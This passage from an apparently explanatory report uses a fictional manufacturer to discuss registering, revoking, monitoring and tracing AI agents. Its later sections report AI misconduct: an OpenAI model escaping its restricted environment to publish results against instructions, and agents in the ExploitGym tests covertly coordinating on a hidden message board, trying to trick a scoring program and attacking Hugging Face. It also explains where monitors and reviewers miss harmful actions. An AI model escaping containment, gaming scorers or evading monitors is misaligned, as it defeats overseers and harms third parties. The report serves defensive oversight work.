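Three of the seven reported the weather, so their answers should change. A fourth recommended pages of Amazon's technical documentation, and its answers moved steadily away from the originals until the researchers' measure of difference reached its maximum. The last three changed only in their error messages, after the researchers reinstalled the same versions of their servers. The likely cause is a shared software library, because the servers accepted a range of versions of it.

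The sample isn't representative, since the researchers chose servers that needed no login and came from reputable publishers. But it does show a gap in content binding, because a hash of the entry would have stayed the same in all seven cases.

### Leases

Leases require agents to renew their own registrations, whereas sweeps leave the work to whoever keeps the registry. Leases suit networks where agents come and go too quickly for anyone to review them.

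*Nexus* (2026), a platform for running agents in the cloud and on local devices, uses leases, which expire unless renewed, to decide which agents can receive requests. Its developers tested the leases on a router with ten pairs of registrations, each with a five-second lease. They renewed one registration in each pair every two seconds and never renewed the other. They then looked up every registration at half-second intervals for twelve seconds. The renewed registrations appeared in all 240 lookups. The others appeared in 100 of 240, disappearing between 5.0 and 5.3 seconds after registration. The test didn't call the agents, so it measured only whether the registry removed old entries on time.

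An agent that crashes has usually just renewed its lease, so the registry keeps listing it until the lease runs out. With the Nexus settings, that would take between three and five seconds. Because agents renew every two seconds, one lost message does no harm, since the next arrives before the lease runs out. If two in a row are lost, the registry drops a working agent.

Longer leases need fewer messages but keep dead agents on the list for longer. The next table gives examples for 10,000 agents, using the ratio of lease to renewal interval from the Nexus test.

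| Lease | Renewal interval | Renewals per day | Time a crashed agent stays listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 432 million | 3 to 5 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 7.2 million | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 25 hours | 10 hours | 24,000 | 15 to 25 hours |

The five-second lease makes sense if other agents send work to whatever address the registry gives them. For an inventory that people read once a week, the 25-hour lease is short enough. Choosing a lease for Marlow's helpers is harder. If a helper gets a five-minute lease and shuts down after 90 seconds, its entry is wrong for the remaining 70% of the lease. The helper should therefore cancel its registration when it finishes, as agents on Nexus do when they stop normally, so that the lease is needed only for crashes.

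Leases also create a problem when the registry restarts. In another Nexus test, a restart of the routing software erased the registrations while the agents kept running. Agents that could only renew an existing registration could not restore their entries, and all 900 requests to them failed during the 30-second test. Agents that registered again when they found their entry missing became reachable within 0.7 seconds of the restart, and 890 of 900 requests succeeded.

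A renewal shows only that some program with the right credentials is still running. The refund script could renew its lease every two minutes for years while its entry lists the wrong owner and the wrong limit. Marlow could add a second lease of, say, six months that only the owner can renew, after confirming that the entry is still correct. If the owner has left, nobody renews it and Marlow finds out. But one unanswered email shouldn't shut down a factory's purchasing, so Marlow should send reminders to the owner's manager well before this lease expires.

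### Withdrawing an agent

Marlow may need to withdraw an agent because a better one has replaced it or because someone has stolen its key. In both cases it has to mark the entry as withdrawn, revoke the agent's credentials, notify everyone who depends on the agent and confirm that its activity has stopped, but the order differs. For a planned replacement, Marlow should notify people first, let the agent finish its orders and then revoke its credentials. After a theft, it should revoke the credentials immediately and notify people afterwards.

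Marking the entry keeps others from choosing the agent, provided they look it up again. Marlow should keep the old entry and never give its name to another agent, because some people approve agents or tools by name and won't notice if something else later appears under that name. In Bharti's data, servers vanished from the registry and came back 778 times, and in 12 of those cases the description had changed. Most of the disappearances were probably brief faults in the registry or the copying. The official registry also ties names to accounts and domains, so a stranger couldn't easily take over a name. A private registry without such checks would have less protection.

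Revocation has to cover the agent's helpers as well. If the purchasing agent has given eight helpers their own credentials, revoking the agent's credential may leave theirs valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for handling agents' authority through contracts, would make revocation cancel every credential derived from the original, including those of agents further down the chain. The revocation document would also settle the legal position of anything the agent did beforehand or attempts afterwards. For this to work, each credential has to record which one it came from, and each system that accepts credentials has to check that the earlier one is still valid.

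To notify the right people, Marlow needs to know who uses the agent. The entry can list known users, and the registry's lookup records can suggest others. Marlow should tell Tessel which orders are still valid, because Tessel may not yet have shipped some from the last few hours.

It is hard to confirm that the agent has stopped, because the usual signs can all be misleading at once, as Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In their example, applied to Marlow, the purchasing agent puts an order in a queue. Marlow then asks the agent to cancel its task and gets a confirmation, revokes its credential and sees its program exit. An hour later, another program takes the order from the queue and places it.

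| Sign | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms cancellation | It accepted or attempted the cancellation | Helpers, queued messages and prepared payments |
| The program exits | That one program has ended | Tasks and credentials that it passed to other systems |
| The issuer revokes a credential | The issuer no longer accepts it | Credentials derived from it and work that others already accepted |

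Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" that blocks the retired agent's authority in the systems that carry out actions, such as the payment system. Once its fence is in place, the payment system rejects any order that relies on that authority, however old the order is. Each system involved then reports what it accepted before its fence went up and which messages it passed on. Marlow can declare the agent stopped only when these reports account for every message. If they show that something is still active, the agent has not stopped. If a report is missing, Marlow cannot tell whether the agent has stopped, and waiting longer without it doesn't settle the question.

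They tested the design in software, without real payment companies or other outside services. An action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in a third that also stopped new authority from being issued. In the runs with a fence, the system rejected the action, even after a restart. These results support the reasoning behind the design but don't show that it is practical, because every outside service would have to install a fence and report on it. If Marlow can neither check what Tessel's system has accepted nor block old orders, it will remain at "cannot tell" for orders that Tessel already holds.

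Shared agents need more care. Suppose two factories use the same price-checking agent and the purchasing agent at one of them must be retired. Shutting down the price checker would interrupt the other factory, but leaving it unchanged might let it finish jobs on the retired agent's authority. Zhu and Wang would keep it running but move its continuing work onto the other factory's authority, and only where that authority is enough by itself.

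### How long the agent can keep acting

The time during which a compromised agent can still do harm is roughly the sum of four delays:

exposure = detection + decision + propagation + remaining credential life

Detection lasts from the theft of the key until someone notices it. The decision then takes time because a person has to find the owner and agree to stop the agent. Propagation is the delay before the decision reaches the system that issues credentials and that system stops renewing them. After that, the last credential it issued still works until it expires.

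The values below are invented averages. At the start, Marlow reviews its logs once a day, takes two hours to decide, has the issuer check a list of withdrawn agents every hour, and uses credentials that last 24 hours. The other columns show the effect of 15-minute credentials, hourly log reviews, and both together.

| Delay, in hours | At the start | 15-minute credentials | Hourly log reviews | Both |
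|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Propagation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remaining credential life | 12 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Total | 26.5 | 14.6 | 15 | 3.1 |

Either change alone removes a little under half of the exposure. With both in place, the decision accounts for most of the remaining exposure, so Marlow would then gain most by letting the person on call suspend an agent without first finding its owner. The calculation optimistically assumes that the first log review after the theft reveals it. It also leaves out queued orders, which can go through after the last credential has expired.

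Propagation can take only seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports a test in which a program that approves agents' actions checked for revocations every five seconds. It began rejecting a revoked agent's requests after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most. If the program lost contact with the revocation service, it rejected all requests once its stored information expired. That is safe, but it means a fault in the revocation service would stop every agent. In the starting example, checking every five seconds instead of every hour would save only half an hour out of 26.5 hours.

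If the payment system itself checked for revocations before each payment, the credential's remaining life would no longer matter. Where that isn't possible, Marlow can limit the number of actions as well as the time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the damage after a revocation depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that places six orders an hour could place up to 144 on a 24-hour credential, and an agent ten times faster could place 1,440. If each credential is good for only ten orders, neither can place more than ten. The limit applies to each credential, so if the agent and its eight helpers each hold one, they could place 90 orders between them. The limit only takes effect once Marlow decides to revoke, because until then the agent can request a new credential each time it uses one up.

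## Monitoring permissions and behaviour while agents run

Marlow can revoke the purchasing agent's credential in seconds, but only after someone notices a problem. The split order was two purchases of the same bearings at €4,900 each. Neither the registry nor a probe would reveal it, so Marlow has to check the orders.

### From a tool call to a review

When the agent calls the payment tool for the second €4,900, the monitoring software must first identify the caller. It attaches one identifier for the registry entry, purchasing-2, and another for the running instance, which could be the agent itself or one of its eight helpers. Both identifiers should come from the credential used to make the call, because an agent can give the wrong name if it identifies itself in a message.

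The software then records the time, the tool, the arguments (supplier, part, quantity and price) and the tool's output. It can do this in the agent's runtime (the program that runs the agent's loop and carries out its calls) or at a gateway in front of the tools.

Next the software compares the call with the agent's registry entry. The payment tool is on the list and €4,900 is below the limit, so the order passes this check. But the agent ordered the same bearings from the same supplier eleven minutes ago. It has never repeated an order so quickly, so the call gets a high score for unusual behaviour. The software holds the order and alerts a buyer, who looks at both orders and the stock level that prompted them. They may be one order split in two, or separate orders for two machines. The buyer records which it was, and Marlow can use that to write a better rule.

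Some alerts don't need a person straight away. Claude Code's auto mode has an AI model review the coding agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. A false alarm typically means one extra attempt. At Marlow, it could do more harm if a production line is waiting for the bearings.

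Each place where Marlow could record the agent's actions has blind spots.

| Collection point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | Tool calls, instructions, memory and any written reasoning the model returns | Programs the agent starts outside the runtime; potentially everything, if an attacker controls the runtime |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Tool names, arguments and responses | Memory and reasoning; actions that take another route, such as an order through a supplier's website |
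| The payment system | Payments and the credentials behind them | The reason for a payment; calls to other tools; which helper paid, if helpers share a credential |
| The AI model's provider | Requests to the model and its answers | What a tool actually did; work that the agent gives to another company's model |

Marlow would do best to combine the runtime's records, which give the context, with the payment system's records, which are better evidence that money moved. A payment with no matching call in the runtime should trigger an immediate alert, since somebody may be using the agent's stolen key.

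### Three comparisons

The purchasing agent has a declared spending limit in its registry entry, a granted limit in its payment credential, and a record of what it has spent.

By comparing granted permissions with declared ones, Marlow would find that the credential has no limit, although the registry entry gives €5,000. Marlow can check this in the payment system's settings before the agent places any orders. People often grant more access than a job needs to save themselves trouble later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost any command. Agents can also grant too much access. One at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried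 to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but the reviewing model blocked it.

The second comparison is between the permissions an agent has used and those it has been granted. Suppose the agent is allowed to edit the stock database but has only read it in the past 90 days. Removing its permission to edit would leave less for a thief to exploit, but 90 days without an edit is weak evidence that the agent doesn't need the permission. If it has to correct a stock record about twice a year, at random times, there is a 61% chance that it makes no corrections in a given 90 days. Marlow should ask the owner before removing the permission and make it easy to restore. Marlow should also record refused requests. Repeated failed attempts to open the payroll database do no damage, but they mean that either the agent's instructions are wrong or someone else is directing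 it.

An agent can pass both of these checks and still behave differently from before. For months the purchasing agent has placed about 40% of its bearing orders with Tessel, and in October the share rises to 90%. Every order is within the limit and uses a permitted tool. Tessel may have cut its prices, the helpers may have stopped returning competing offers, or someone may have hidden instructions in a supplier's message. Comparing present with past behaviour shows Marlow only that the change needs investigating. It also relies on the past behaviour having been sound, so it would not flag an agent that had improperly favoured Tessel from its first day.

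### How behaviour changes under an unchanged entry

An update to a hosted AI model can change an agent's behaviour without changing the agent's registry entry. For example, after an update, a purchasing agent might take the word "urgent" more literally and order after one quote instead of three.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems safely, gives a simple measure of such changes. It is the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

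D = Pr[old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome]

Marlow could keep 200 past purchase requests, run them against a simulated supplier and sort the results into "order", "ask a person" and "decline". If 14 results differ after an update, D is 7%. The new version may be better in all 14 cases, but someone should read them. D would miss a switch to a more expensive supplier if the agent still orders, so *RADE* recommends scoring the correctness of the answers as well. Marlow should also run the old version twice, because AI models often vary between runs. If those two runs differ on 5% of requests, a 7% difference after the update is weak evidence of a change.

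Memory is harder to test because each instance builds up its own. Many agents save notes from past tasks and summarise them as they accumulate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort a preference. At Marlow, "choose Tessel if prices are within 2%" could become "prefers Tessel" and then "always use Tessel". The copies at the four factories might start identical but differ considerably after six months. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss these differences, so Marlow has to load each copy's current notes before running the 200 requests.

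To find out whether a note is responsible, *DriftGuard* (2026) compares pairs of runs that differ in what the agent remembers. It looks for changes in which tools the agent chooses, the arguments it supplies and how its calls are structured. It then checks whether the change harmed security or made the task fail, since a different action may be just as good. Marlow could replay one bearing purchase with and without the Tessel note. If the agent collects three quotes only when the note is missing, the note is the cause. Testing every note this way would take many extra runs, so it makes more sense after an alarm than as a routine check.

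### Rules, baselines and AI reviewers

A fixed rule requiring approval to spend more than €5,000 a week on one part could have stopped the split order. Rules like this are fast, give the same answer every time and are easy to explain to the buyer whose order they hold up. But they cover only what somebody thought of in advance, and a badly written rule can be worse than none. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that took only seven millionths of a second per run. In one experiment it withheld the answers to 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those wrong, fewer than the 130 or so expected in 186 tasks picked at random. One of the monitor's patterns, meant to pick out numbers, also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

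A statistical baseline doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. Software learns from healthy runs what normally comes next and measures how far each new step departs from that. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, adds up these departures so that a series of small ones can raise an alarm:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + z − κ)

Here z is how many standard deviations above normal the latest step was, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, suspicious behaviour can trigger an alarm even if no single step looks remarkable. If every step is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, the total grows by 1 each time and passes the alarm level at the sixth step.

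An AI reviewer can handle questions that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether "sort out the bearings" authorises a purchase, but it can also be persuaded to give a wrong answer. Anthropic therefore shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, which might excuse a bad action, and the tools' output, which might include instructions an attacker has planted in a web page. Without that output, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got a job number from a real query or made it up. At Marlow, such a reviewer would see the order but not the quote that led to it.

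Companies can also have AI models apply written rules to agents' actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this with 28 rules and 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised one model's detection rate from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of 252 harmless actions it needlessly interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor, and the calls were synthetic, so the rates may not hold for real agents. But detection improved on all 23 models in that comparison, which suggests that Marlow should spend some time on the wording of its rules before paying for a stronger model.

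### What the evaluations found

Dubey compared all three approaches on agents that used small AI models to complete tasks with tools. The fixed checks recalculated each run's total from the tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | 96% | 0 of 63 healthy runs |
| Statistical baseline | 54% | 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%) |
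| AI judge, tested on a different set of runs | 55% | 5% |

Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in these same runs. On later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and still raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. That is an excellent result for tasks with a correct total and a known list of steps. Marlow could use the same method to check that an order matches its quote, but no such calculation can show whether Tessel was the right supplier.

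The judge and the baseline had different weaknesses. The judge caught all 21 runs in which the agent had strayed from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. The baseline caught every run with corrupted data in the same collection. Both the baseline and the checks can work while the agent is still running, and the baseline added less than a thousandth of a second per step. A further check, on whether a tool's answer had a valid form, flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the fault.

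A baseline fitted to one model can work badly on another. Dubey fitted one to agents running on one model and applied it to agents running on another, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random failed run above a random healthy one, was 0.53, when guessing would give 0.5. Refitting it to the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89. A model update could therefore give Marlow many false alarms just when it most needs to know what has changed. Marlow would have to refit the baseline on runs that someone has checked, or the software would treat the new model's mistakes as normal. Dubey's study is a preprint about failed tasks, and it doesn't measure how well any of these methods detect agents that exceed their permissions.

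AI judges did much worse in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studied agents that claim success after failing. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a detector trained to find these false claims caught 72% of them. The best AI judge caught 13%, and random flagging would have caught 10%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

The most detailed figures on permission breaches come from Anthropic's assessment of its own product. Its reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had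 gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to an action it didn't cover.

Anthropic later compared the reviewer with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of their permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and obvious dangers are easier for an automated reviewer to catch. A buyer at Marlow who checks three large orders a day might do far better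 than the testers, but a buyer who had to approve a hundred small ones would probably start approving them without checking.

Auto mode does much worse on harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that it should have allowed (20%). Some actions, such as edits to files within the project, never go to the reviewer, but auto mode still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions of the kinds that do. This account is second-hand, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but it is still a good reason not to apply Anthropic's 17% to Marlow's agents, whose mistakes may be of a different kind.

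Stricter settings don't necessarily help, because they can block legitimate actions. The security system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions by default, but 18 of them at maximum security. A single classifier caused 14 of the 18 errors because its developers had trained it on the text of attacks, but the system used it to judge ordinary actions such as sending an email.

The delay added by AI review varies widely. *StateMirror* (2026), which looks for tool calls that a coding agent has based on invented details, measured median delays of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action for AI judges, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for checking the agent's claims directly against its workspace. The model that improved so much in Beno's test took 0.12 seconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. A 15-second delay hardly matters before a €4,900 order, but if one of Marlow's helpers makes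 ten calls in a 90-second run, waiting 15 seconds for each would take longer than the job itself.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

All of these methods work less well when each step is harmless and only the sequence is wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, involving a model built to work alone for long periods. During an internal test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, can pause a session, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue.

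OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. The July post doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of how much the monitoring improved. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that staff have since tuned it to interrupt less.

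When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended this kind of monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Such monitors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The September overview acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

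This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour is a plausible explanation, and OpenAI's other alignment tests support it. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from weaker detection. Anthropic's reviewer avoids this problem because it never reads the agent's reasoning, but it also misses any warning the reasoning might contain.

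### Privacy and power

Marlow's logs would contain staff requests, Tessel's confidential prices and perhaps customers' complaints. A personal agent's logs would be far more intimate. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such records for unjustified surveillance. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through one company.

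Businesses also have reasons to object to monitoring. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note that data on where companies use AI could reveal market opportunities to competitors, and that reports of misuse could teach others how to do it. They also doubt that industry-funded self-monitoring will work well without suitable incentives. Independent monitors would need money and access, and that access would expose sensitive records to more people.

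One reply is to keep less detailed logs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) suggests that this would make attacks harder to detect. The study used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the tools' inputs or outputs. A detector that used only metadata (tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments) had an AUROC of 0.64. With the text of the calls and responses, it reached 0.92, and a simpler type of classifier reached 0.975. The attackers had mostly changed the content of calls rather than the choice of tools. If someone replaced the bank account number in one of Marlow's payments, the metadata would look almost the same.

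The advantage of full text may be smaller in practice. All the attacked sessions came from one AI model and the normal ones from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. On a second dataset, the classifiers that used full text scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Metadata is enough for some jobs, such as spotting a tool that isn't in the agent's registry entry.

Marlow could avoid part of this trade-off by inspecting the full text as it passes and storing only a summary. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that some cloud providers already offered business customers a service without logs, on condition that software checked for abuse in real time. One of them, Google, still kept records for 72 hours. But if the live check misses something, investigators will have little evidence to examine afterwards.

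Keeping records for a limited time is a milder restriction, and the right period depends on the harm. A week of records is enough to find a split order, but a gradual shift towards one supplier may take months to show. Chan and colleagues note that some harms appear only after the agent responsible has stopped running. Marlow could delete the full text after 30 days and keep monthly totals for each supplier for several years. The totals would show the shift without preserving anyone's messages.

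A company could also keep full logs and let people read them only after an incident. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators ask for specific records, give a compelling reason and, where the records identify users, get approval from an outside adjudicator. Researchers and regulators with broader questions could get statistics or records without names. But somebody has to notice an incident before they can ask for the records. Automated alerts can help, because software can flag a suspicious payment without anyone reading the rest of the log.

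These limits mean little if the company holding the logs can change the rules by itself. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. On a smaller scale, Marlow could encrypt its full logs and split the key between the IT manager and a staff representative, so neither could open them alone.

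## Following work and messages between agents

A production planner at Marlow's second factory asks the purchasing agent for €16,000 worth of bearings by Friday. The agent may spend only €5,000 without approval, and the buyer who could approve more is away. The agent asks its copies at the other three factories for help, as it often does when stock runs low. Each of the four orders €4,000 worth from Tessel, and the other factories send their bearings on to the second. Every order is within the limit, but Marlow has spent €16,000 without the approval its rule requires.

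Checking each agent separately wouldn't reveal this, because none of them ordered twice or overspent. Confidential information can leak in a similar way. Suppose a helper is allowed to read an offer from one of Tessel's competitors and report it to the purchasing agent, which is allowed to negotiate with Tessel. If the purchasing agent shows Tessel the offer to get a discount, both agents have used only the permissions Marlow gave them, but nobody at Marlow agreed to share the offer.

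Marlow can notice either problem only by tracing the actions of several agents back to one task. A delegation chain is the series of users and agents through which a task and the authority to carry it out pass.

### What each handover should carry

Whenever an agent passes on work, Marlow's software should attach a record of the task's identifier, who asked for it, which agent is passing it on, and which permissions apply to this piece of work. The records for the planner's bearings might look like this.

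| Handover | Task | Original user | Passed on by | Permissions for this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to purchasing-2 | T-318 | Planner, factory 2 | Planner | Spend up to €5,000 on bearings; start eight helpers |
| purchasing-2 to helper 5 | T-318 | Planner, factory 2 | purchasing-2 | Read one supplier's offer |
| purchasing-2 to purchasing-3 | T-318 | Planner, factory 2 | purchasing-2 | Spend from the same €5,000 |

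The permissions can only shrink along the chain. An agent that receives work may do only what both it and the agent passing on the work are permitted to do, and often less. Purchasing-3 can normally spend €5,000 on its own factory's orders, but on task T-318 it can spend only what is left of the planner's €5,000.

The payment system has to keep one running total for the task, because copying a spending limit into each handover lets the agents exceed it together. If the purchasing agent and eight helpers each received a €5,000 limit, they could spend €45,000 between them. In the planner's case, the payment system would accept the first €4,000 order but hold the second until a person approved it, because the second would bring the total to €8,000.

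This works only if agents can't write the records themselves. An agent that could open new tasks could give each order its own identifier, so every total would start at zero. Marlow should let only people and approved schedules open tasks, and have its software sign each record so the payment system can detect changes.

The damage from a missing field depends on the field. Without the task identifier, the payment system treats the four orders as unrelated. If the original user is missing, an agent may do things for the planner that the planner has no right to do, such as opening a supplier's contract. Without the name of the delegating agent, an investigator can't trace a leak back through the chain, and Marlow can't find every agent whose authority came from one it has revoked. If the narrowed permissions are missing, purchasing-3 falls back on its own €5,000 limit. The safest response to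 an incomplete record is to refuse the work, but one old program that doesn't pass the fields on could then stop a whole chain.

Marlow can enforce all this on its own systems, but not on Tessel's. It may not want to tell Tessel who the planner is, so it could send a random reference that only Marlow can match to the task. Tessel's sales agent might then pass the order to a warehouse's agent under a new number. Unless Tessel records that the new number and Marlow's reference belong to the same order, the chain of records ends at Tessel. Permissions are even harder to enforce, because Marlow can send a technical drawing "for this quote only" but can't stop Tessel's agent from forwarding it. A contract could require Tessel to return a signed list of the agents that handled the order, but Marlow couldn't check that the list was complete.

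### Snapshots of a running network

Marlow can learn from delegation records how work reached an agent, but not what all the agents are doing at 10:00. *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas, 2025) gives four reasons why that is hard to find out. First, nobody can see the whole network, and agents may keep their inner workings private even from the agent that called them. Second, what happens next often depends on outside events, such as whether a flight still has seats. Third, messages take time, so the first agent may have moved on before the last one reports. Fourth, agents choose other agents as the work proceeds, so there may be no complete list of participants at the start.

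In Biswas's method, software attached to each agent logs the messages it sends and receives and every change in its state. An agent can be waiting, executing, suspended, cancelling, cancelled, finished, or undoing finished work. To take a snapshot, a collector reads the log of the agent at the top of the task up to the chosen time. That log lists the agents it had called by then, so the collector reads their logs next, then those of any agents they had called, and so on. For an order at Marlow, the collector would go from the purchasing agent to the eight helpers and Tessel's agent, then to the warehouse's agent if Tessel shared its agent's log.

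Clocks that disagree can produce an impossible picture. Suppose a helper's clock runs two seconds fast. The helper sends a price at 09:59:59 but logs the time as 10:00:01. If the collector stops reading both logs at 10:00:00, the purchasing agent appears to have received a price that nobody sent. Biswas's remedy is to read the called agents' logs a little further:

end of a called agent's log = *t* + clock skew

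Here *t* is where the caller's log ends, and the skew is the difference between the clocks. With a two-second allowance, the price appears in both logs. But if the helper's clock is accurate, the extra two seconds can cause the opposite error. The helper's log might include a cancellation that the purchasing agent sent at 10:00:01, just after the point where the collector stopped reading the purchasing agent's log. The collector should therefore match the messages in the two logs and ignore any that one log shows as received but the other doesn't show as sent, along with whatever the helper did in response.

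Biswas describes a snapshot as a state that "might have occurred", and its usefulness depends on the question.

| Question at Marlow | Can a snapshot answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has helper 5 finished? | Yes, from that helper's log alone |
| Have all eight helpers finished? | Yes, because a helper that has finished can't later become one that never did |
| How often has Tessel's agent been suspended? | Yes, up to the time of the snapshot |
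| What was Tessel's agent doing when Marlow placed the order? | Only if a snapshot captured that moment |

Full logs with accurate times could often be used to answer the last question afterwards, unless the two events were closer together than the error in the clocks. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear how well the method would work with thousands of agents or missing logs. The method also assumes that every participant was called by another, so two agents that start separately and find each other on their own would never appear in the same snapshot.

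### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to exploit a known weakness in software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some discovered they could leave each other messages through a shared service that supplied their software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

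METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

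Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Some became coordinators that assigned work to other agents. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. In 9 of 30 runs that METR picked at random, the agent had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. These assignments formed a kind of delegation chain, but no person had authorised the work at the top.

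Parts of the agents' behaviour made sense only when they were viewed as a group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results could help the others. In the log of one such agent, this could look like an ordinary failed run. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, even though they had many different tasks.

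METR's counts are approximate because AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account of some events.

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

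| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known post on an earlier message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board; the on-call team advises that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package service and shuts it down |
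| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
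| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

### What a complete registry would have shown

Since OpenAI had launched every agent itself, it could in principle have had a registry of all of them. Each entry could have listed the agent's model, its task, the team responsible and its permissions, which didn't include contact with the other agents. Even if every entry had been correct on 11 July, the registry would not have revealed the message board.

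A registry could still have made the investigation easier if each agent had used its own credential. Until early July the agents shared one credential for the package service, so it couldn't show which agent had written a message. OpenAI then withdrew that credential from new tests, but the July board had no reliable check on who was writing. Agents chose their own names, and one admitted posting as another by accident. On 13 July some began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR found at least 19 agents that had published keys, but one agent acted on a signed message without first checking the signature.

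The investigators had to work out afterwards which agent had written each message. They took 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 records of agents' runs for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely agent for six more. The records didn't give times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. The whole investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. If the service had logged each agent's own credential with its messages, the investigators could have looked up the authors in the registry.

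### What monitoring of messages would have added

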